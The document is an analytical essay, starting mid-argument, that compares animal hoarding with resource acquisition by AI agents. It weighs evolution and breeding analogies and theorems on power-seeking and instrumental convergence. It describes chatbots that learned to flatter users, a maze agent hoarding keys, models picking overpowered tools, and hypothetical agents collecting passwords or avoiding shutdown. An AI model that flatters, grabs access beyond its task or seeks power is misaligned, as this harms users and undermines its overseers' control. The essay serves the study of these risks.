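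4. New conditions keep the triggers but remove the usual stops.
5. Therefore the system acquires more than it can use, and no final goal explains the surplus.

The evidence for a past benefit (premise 1) is good in hamsters, reasonable in foxes and weak in hoarding disorder. It is strongest for the agent in the maze of keys and chests, because the researchers set the reward themselves. It is much harder to judge for commercial language models, because outsiders usually can't see which actions earned reward in training.

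The evidence for separate triggers (premise 2) is strong in animals, where a hormone can greatly increase how much food an animal stores but barely change how much it eats. Language models also have triggers of a kind, such as tool errors, but the resulting behavior looked more like persistence with the task than an interest in authority.

Gulls flying away from a fox and an agent in a maze running out of keys are clear examples of limits imposed from outside (premise 3). But some dispositions include their own limit. Killer flies ignore targets once they are sated, so a sudden abundance of targets would not make them catch more than they need. The argument therefore fails for any AI system that has learned when it has enough, and whether a system has learned this depends on whether its training ever gave it enough.

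People partly control whether new conditions remove the stops (premise 4). Those who build a henhouse remove them by accident. An agent that runs for weeks with a large budget might also lack them if it was trained only on short tasks with scarce resources, but its operators could give it a spending limit.

Even if all four premises hold, overshoot may not last. Animals can get used to plenty, as Ternovski's weasels and polecats did. An apparent surplus may also serve a goal, as the weasels' winter stores did. The argument gives reason to expect overshoot only when nothing replaces the old stops, and it includes no estimate of how often that happens.

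### How to tell the two apart

The two accounts lead to different expectations about the same agent:

| Question | Acquiring as a means to a goal | A drive with its own triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop when more is useless? | Yes, if acquiring has any cost | Not until the trigger goes away or the drive is satiated |
| Does it spread to new kinds of resource? | Yes, to anything that would help | Only to things that resemble the old trigger |
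| Does it respond to information? | Yes, news that a resource is useless ends the interest | Little, or only after repeated experience |
| Does it depend on cues? | Only as evidence, so the agent also looks for resources it can't see | Strongly |

The 32 paperclips show why the cost matters in the top row. When acquiring is free, a careful planner and an agent with a blind drive may both keep acquiring forever. A small cost makes it possible to tell them apart, because the planner will stop when the next unit is no longer worth it.

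Most of the animal cases, including the foxes among the sleeping gulls and the insects on solar panels, fit the right-hand column, though not perfectly. Rats stored less when the food was further away and refused wooden blocks that looked and smelled like food, so even a fairly narrow drive can take some account of effort and usefulness. People with hoarding disorder fall between the columns because they can reason about future use, but this reasoning often does little to limit what they keep.

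Language models are harder to test in this way because they receive information and cues through the same channel. If an operator tells an agent that it needs no more servers, the agent may stop because it understands that more servers would be useless, or because the sentence resembles instructions it learned to obey. A more informative test would let the agent work out that it needs no more servers, for example from a calendar entry showing that the project ended last week.

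Narrow overshoot is also very different from a general pursuit of power. An agent that pursues power takes whatever would help it achieve its goals, including things it has never encountered, and protects its position against anyone who might interfere. Collecting spare keys would not lead the agent in the maze to seek money or to prevent its operators from switching it off. Narrow overshoot can still do great harm, as foxes did to Australian mammals, but the harm comes from one kind of act repeated many times.

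An agent's overshoot would look much more like a pursuit of power if its trigger were broad, for example if it had learned to take anything that gives access to a computer system, including passwords, accounts and permissions. The two accounts can also combine. A drive may make an agent want something for its own sake, and the agent may then reason about how to get it. A stamp collector, for example, can spend years planning how to obtain one stamp. Similarly, a highly capable agent that simply wanted keys would have a reason to control the supply of keys, so instrumental convergence would apply to it too.

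### Squirrels and the dispute over evolution

This combination is close to what some of the most pessimistic writers on AI expect. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case using the example of squirrels. Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters, and their descendants now hoard nuts because they want to. A squirrel could in principle store food as part of a plan to survive and breed, but that would take a brain that understands winter. The instinct evolved long before such a brain could.

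Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training works similarly, by strengthening whatever most easily improves measured performance. In their example, training often rewarded chatbots for flattering users, and the chatbots seem to have acquired a general impulse to flatter, which can seriously harm a user at risk of psychosis. They think a superintelligent system would quite probably pass through a stage with many such shallow drives and end up with a variety of badly aimed goals.

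They add that squirrels are bad at hoarding, since the few studies they know of suggest that squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they store. But a store can be worth making even if most of it is lost, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Flattery is not a case of acquisition, but it is a better example because it comes from a trained system and, as in the animal cases, a habit that was rewarded in training continues where it does harm.

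The AI researcher Pope (2023) rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Pope argues that human evolution is not evidence that the goals of AI systems will go badly astray, or that there will be a "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when the systems' abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods for keeping them safe stop working.

Pope mainly argues that evolution and AI training adjust different things. Evolution adjusts genes, which build a brain that does its own learning. Pope estimates that a brain makes about two adjustments per second, or roughly 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. Death then wipes out what the brain has learned, except what culture passes on. AI developers adjust the network itself and do not normally leave a vastly larger learning process running unsupervised inside it.

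In Pope's view, a modern brain and an ancestral brain are separate training runs with different data. One learns among supermarkets and the other learned among wild plants, so it is unsurprising that they produce different behaviour. Pope concludes that a modern person with a sweet tooth is unlike an AI system that engineers trained in one environment and released in another, because no one alive today learned in the Pleistocene environment.

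*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope sets the standard too high. If we dismiss a past case whenever we understand its mechanism and that mechanism does not directly apply to AI, we would have to discard most arguments from comparable cases. *The Standard Analogy* defends the comparison differently, arguing that the differences between evolution and training do not affect the lesson. Evolution selected for fitness, yet fitness is not among human motives, so a mind's aims may not visibly resemble the criterion that shaped it.

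Pope's objection is strongest for people, who learn a great deal during their lives. It is weaker for bank voles, which inherited a readiness to attack crickets even though they had never encountered one. Researchers trained the maze agent in one environment and then tested it in another, a description that Pope says doesn't fit modern humans. The agent acquired more than it needed, so we can show that this can happen in AI without relying on evolution.

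Pope seems right that we can't use how far people have strayed from fitness to predict how far AI systems will stray. But rejecting evolution even as an illustration goes too far, because at least one mechanism, the spread of traits that merely accompany success, applies to both. The animal cases can suggest what to look for in AI systems, but we need experiments on those systems to establish whether it is there.

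### Genes, bodies and breeders

Critics of the evolution analogy often propose a more optimistic one. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to the breeding of dogs from wolves. Breeders choose the animals' living conditions and which traits to reward, just as AI developers choose the training data, tasks and reward. Most dog breeds, apart from some bred for aggression, rarely attack people unprompted, so deliberate selection can produce fairly reliable good behaviour.

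Training is also more precise than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, calculates how to adjust each connection in the network to improve its performance on the examples it has just processed. A large network can also learn concepts such as "what the user would want", whereas a dog's genes contain no concept of what people want from dogs. The essay concedes that a network may not act on a concept it has learned.

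When the right rule and the wrong rule earn the same reward, as they did in the training mazes, gradient descent has no error to correct, so its precision doesn't help. Breeders have been similarly surprised, for example by the Dobermans that collect shoes and toys.

The ability to test and retrain AI systems makes a larger difference. It gives good reason to expect less overshoot in them than in animals, at least for failures that engineers have thought to test for.

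Animals' bodies also limit how much they can acquire. A squirrel gets tired, carries only a few nuts at a time and has to watch for hawks, so it can bury only so many nuts a day even if nothing in its brain makes it stop. A software agent does not tire, and copying a million files may take it little more effort than copying ten, so an agent with the same disposition could acquire much more. But operators can set exact limits on an agent's budget, storage and permissions, which no one can do for a wild animal.

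AI systems also lack the internal states that control food storing in rodents. A language model has no fat reserves, and what it does next depends on its trained network and the text it is processing. We therefore can't use experiments on fasting and ghrelin to predict what would start or stop acquisition in a language model.

Competition may matter too. *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection is so competitive that even alien life would plausibly share human vices such as a hunger for dominance and power, and notes that optimists think the comparison does not hold for AI. Animals store food partly to keep it from rivals. An AI system that trains alone on coding problems has no rivals, so it has one less reason to take more than it needs. But developers can train agents against one another, and language models learn from text written by people who compete.

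### Only the striking failures

The animal cases are also a biased sample, because zoologists write papers about a night when foxes kill hundreds of gulls and not about a fox that takes only one. Reports on AI have the same bias, because an agent that eats far past its target is more interesting than one that stays near it.

Suppose 1,000 tendencies to acquire things are exposed to new conditions, and 20 of them lead to acquiring far more than is needed. A reviewer who collects those 20 cases will have a long and convincing list, although the rate is 2%. If 500 had led to excess, the reviewer could have compiled the same list. The list shows that such excess is possible and can help explain how it happens, but it is almost useless for estimating how common it is.

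Some evidence from animals and people includes cases without overshoot, such as the feral cats in Australia, the predatory mites and the many people who live among cheap goods without hoarding. A fair estimate for AI would require researchers to choose the dispositions and new conditions before they know what the systems will do, and then publish every result.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) raises a related objection to the maze example, that many examples of goal misgeneralization come from very simple systems. Thorstad thinks a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed, the answer was that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests.

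Broad training probably rules out many crude mistakes. But GPT-4o's answer shows only that it could explain the mistake, not that it would avoid making it while playing. The Qwen models often chose tools that they could evidently identify as more powerful than necessary.

### Would most goals favour power?

Thorstad mainly criticizes the instrumental convergence thesis, which conflates two claims: that power or resources would help an agent achieve its goals, and that the agent will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. Thorstad argues that predicting a catastrophe requires showing an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

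Some researchers have tried to prove part of this mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) showed that in many environments, for most of the rewards an agent could have, the best strategy tends to keep options open. In a simplified example, an agent can spend the rest of its existence in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign five different rewards to the five states in every possible order, being switched off is the best state in only one-fifth of the arrangements, and the agent does better by avoiding it in the rest.

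Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and there are four others, the best state lies in Dreamland in 20 of every 24 arrangements, or 83%. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If they would, adding a Dreamland is an easy remedy for power-seeking. But if they would not, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

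The objection seems right about real training, which does not select rewards at random. Turner and colleagues' theorem describes what would be best under most possible rewards, but it does not establish whether a trained system resembles one whose reward was picked at random.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has randomly chosen desires. Even then, Gallow finds, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means is mostly false. In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more options or a series of choices, she is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or survival.

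The bias towards later choices can be quite strong. Suppose that five prizes appear on five successive days, and that Sia knows what they are but can take only one. She should take the first prize only if it is her favourite, so there is an 80% chance that she will wait. But having more choices does not always make her safer. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can choose an option that is certain to keep her alive but ends the game, or she can play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. The bias favours roulette because it can lead to further choices.

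Gallow accepts that, in particular decisions, choices which allow more choices later may overlap with acquiring resources. Money, for example, is useful largely because it allows many different purchases later. The extent of the overlap depends on the drawbacks of acquiring resources. Gallow points out that if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the delivery.

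In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or give them a wider range of probabilities. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

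Real choices seldom work like this, because most involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know. The proof's example is easy to follow with four outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

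| Agent | Chance of a good outcome in A | Chance of a good outcome in B |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome but one | 100% | 83% |
| Content with only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

Agents may want different kinds of power, and neither kind is simply greater than the other. The power to prevent the worst outcomes appeals to an agent that is easy to please, while one that is hard to please wants to be able to bring about the best. Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, which lets an agent bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent with goals would find this attractive, unless it had to sacrifice a great deal to get it or already had very good prospects. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting what an agent will do when it could take control of nearly everything, and least useful when the agent is one of many rivals of similar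 strength.

### Systems with no settled goal

All these results concern agents that have a final goal, even if nobody knows what it is. Tarsney excludes agents that value every outcome equally, because they have, in effect, no final goals. Such an agent would have no reason to prefer power or anything else, and would choose at random.

A bundle of drives has preferences, but they depend on which trigger is present, and they may conflict. Tinbergen's gull alternated between sitting on a red wooden egg and pecking it. It was not indifferent to the egg, but no single ranking of outcomes explains what it did. Gallow and Tarsney both assume instead an agent that ranks outcomes consistently and chooses the option with the best outcome on average. Some writers argue that training would eventually make any system consistent, because inconsistent agents can be led into guaranteed losses. Tarsney is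 sceptical of that argument, and it would in any case apply only where training punished the inconsistency.

For a system without a settled goal, then, these theorems neither predict power-seeking nor rule out excess acquisition. Gallow's doubts about resource-seeking do not apply to a system that takes passwords whenever it sees them, because that habit does not depend on reasoning from a goal. Finding such a habit also would not confirm that AI systems pursue power by default.

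Present language-model agents may acquire things partly because they help with a goal and partly out of a leftover drive. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug gives it a temporary goal, and while it works, it has reason to seek whatever would help. A short task with a clear end gives it little reason to accumulate anything, but an instruction to make as much money as possible gives it reason to keep accumulating indefinitely. If an agent kept gathering passwords after it had fixed the bug and had no work left, a leftover drive would be a more natural explanation than a hidden plan, though someone would still have to check that the passwords were not for later use.
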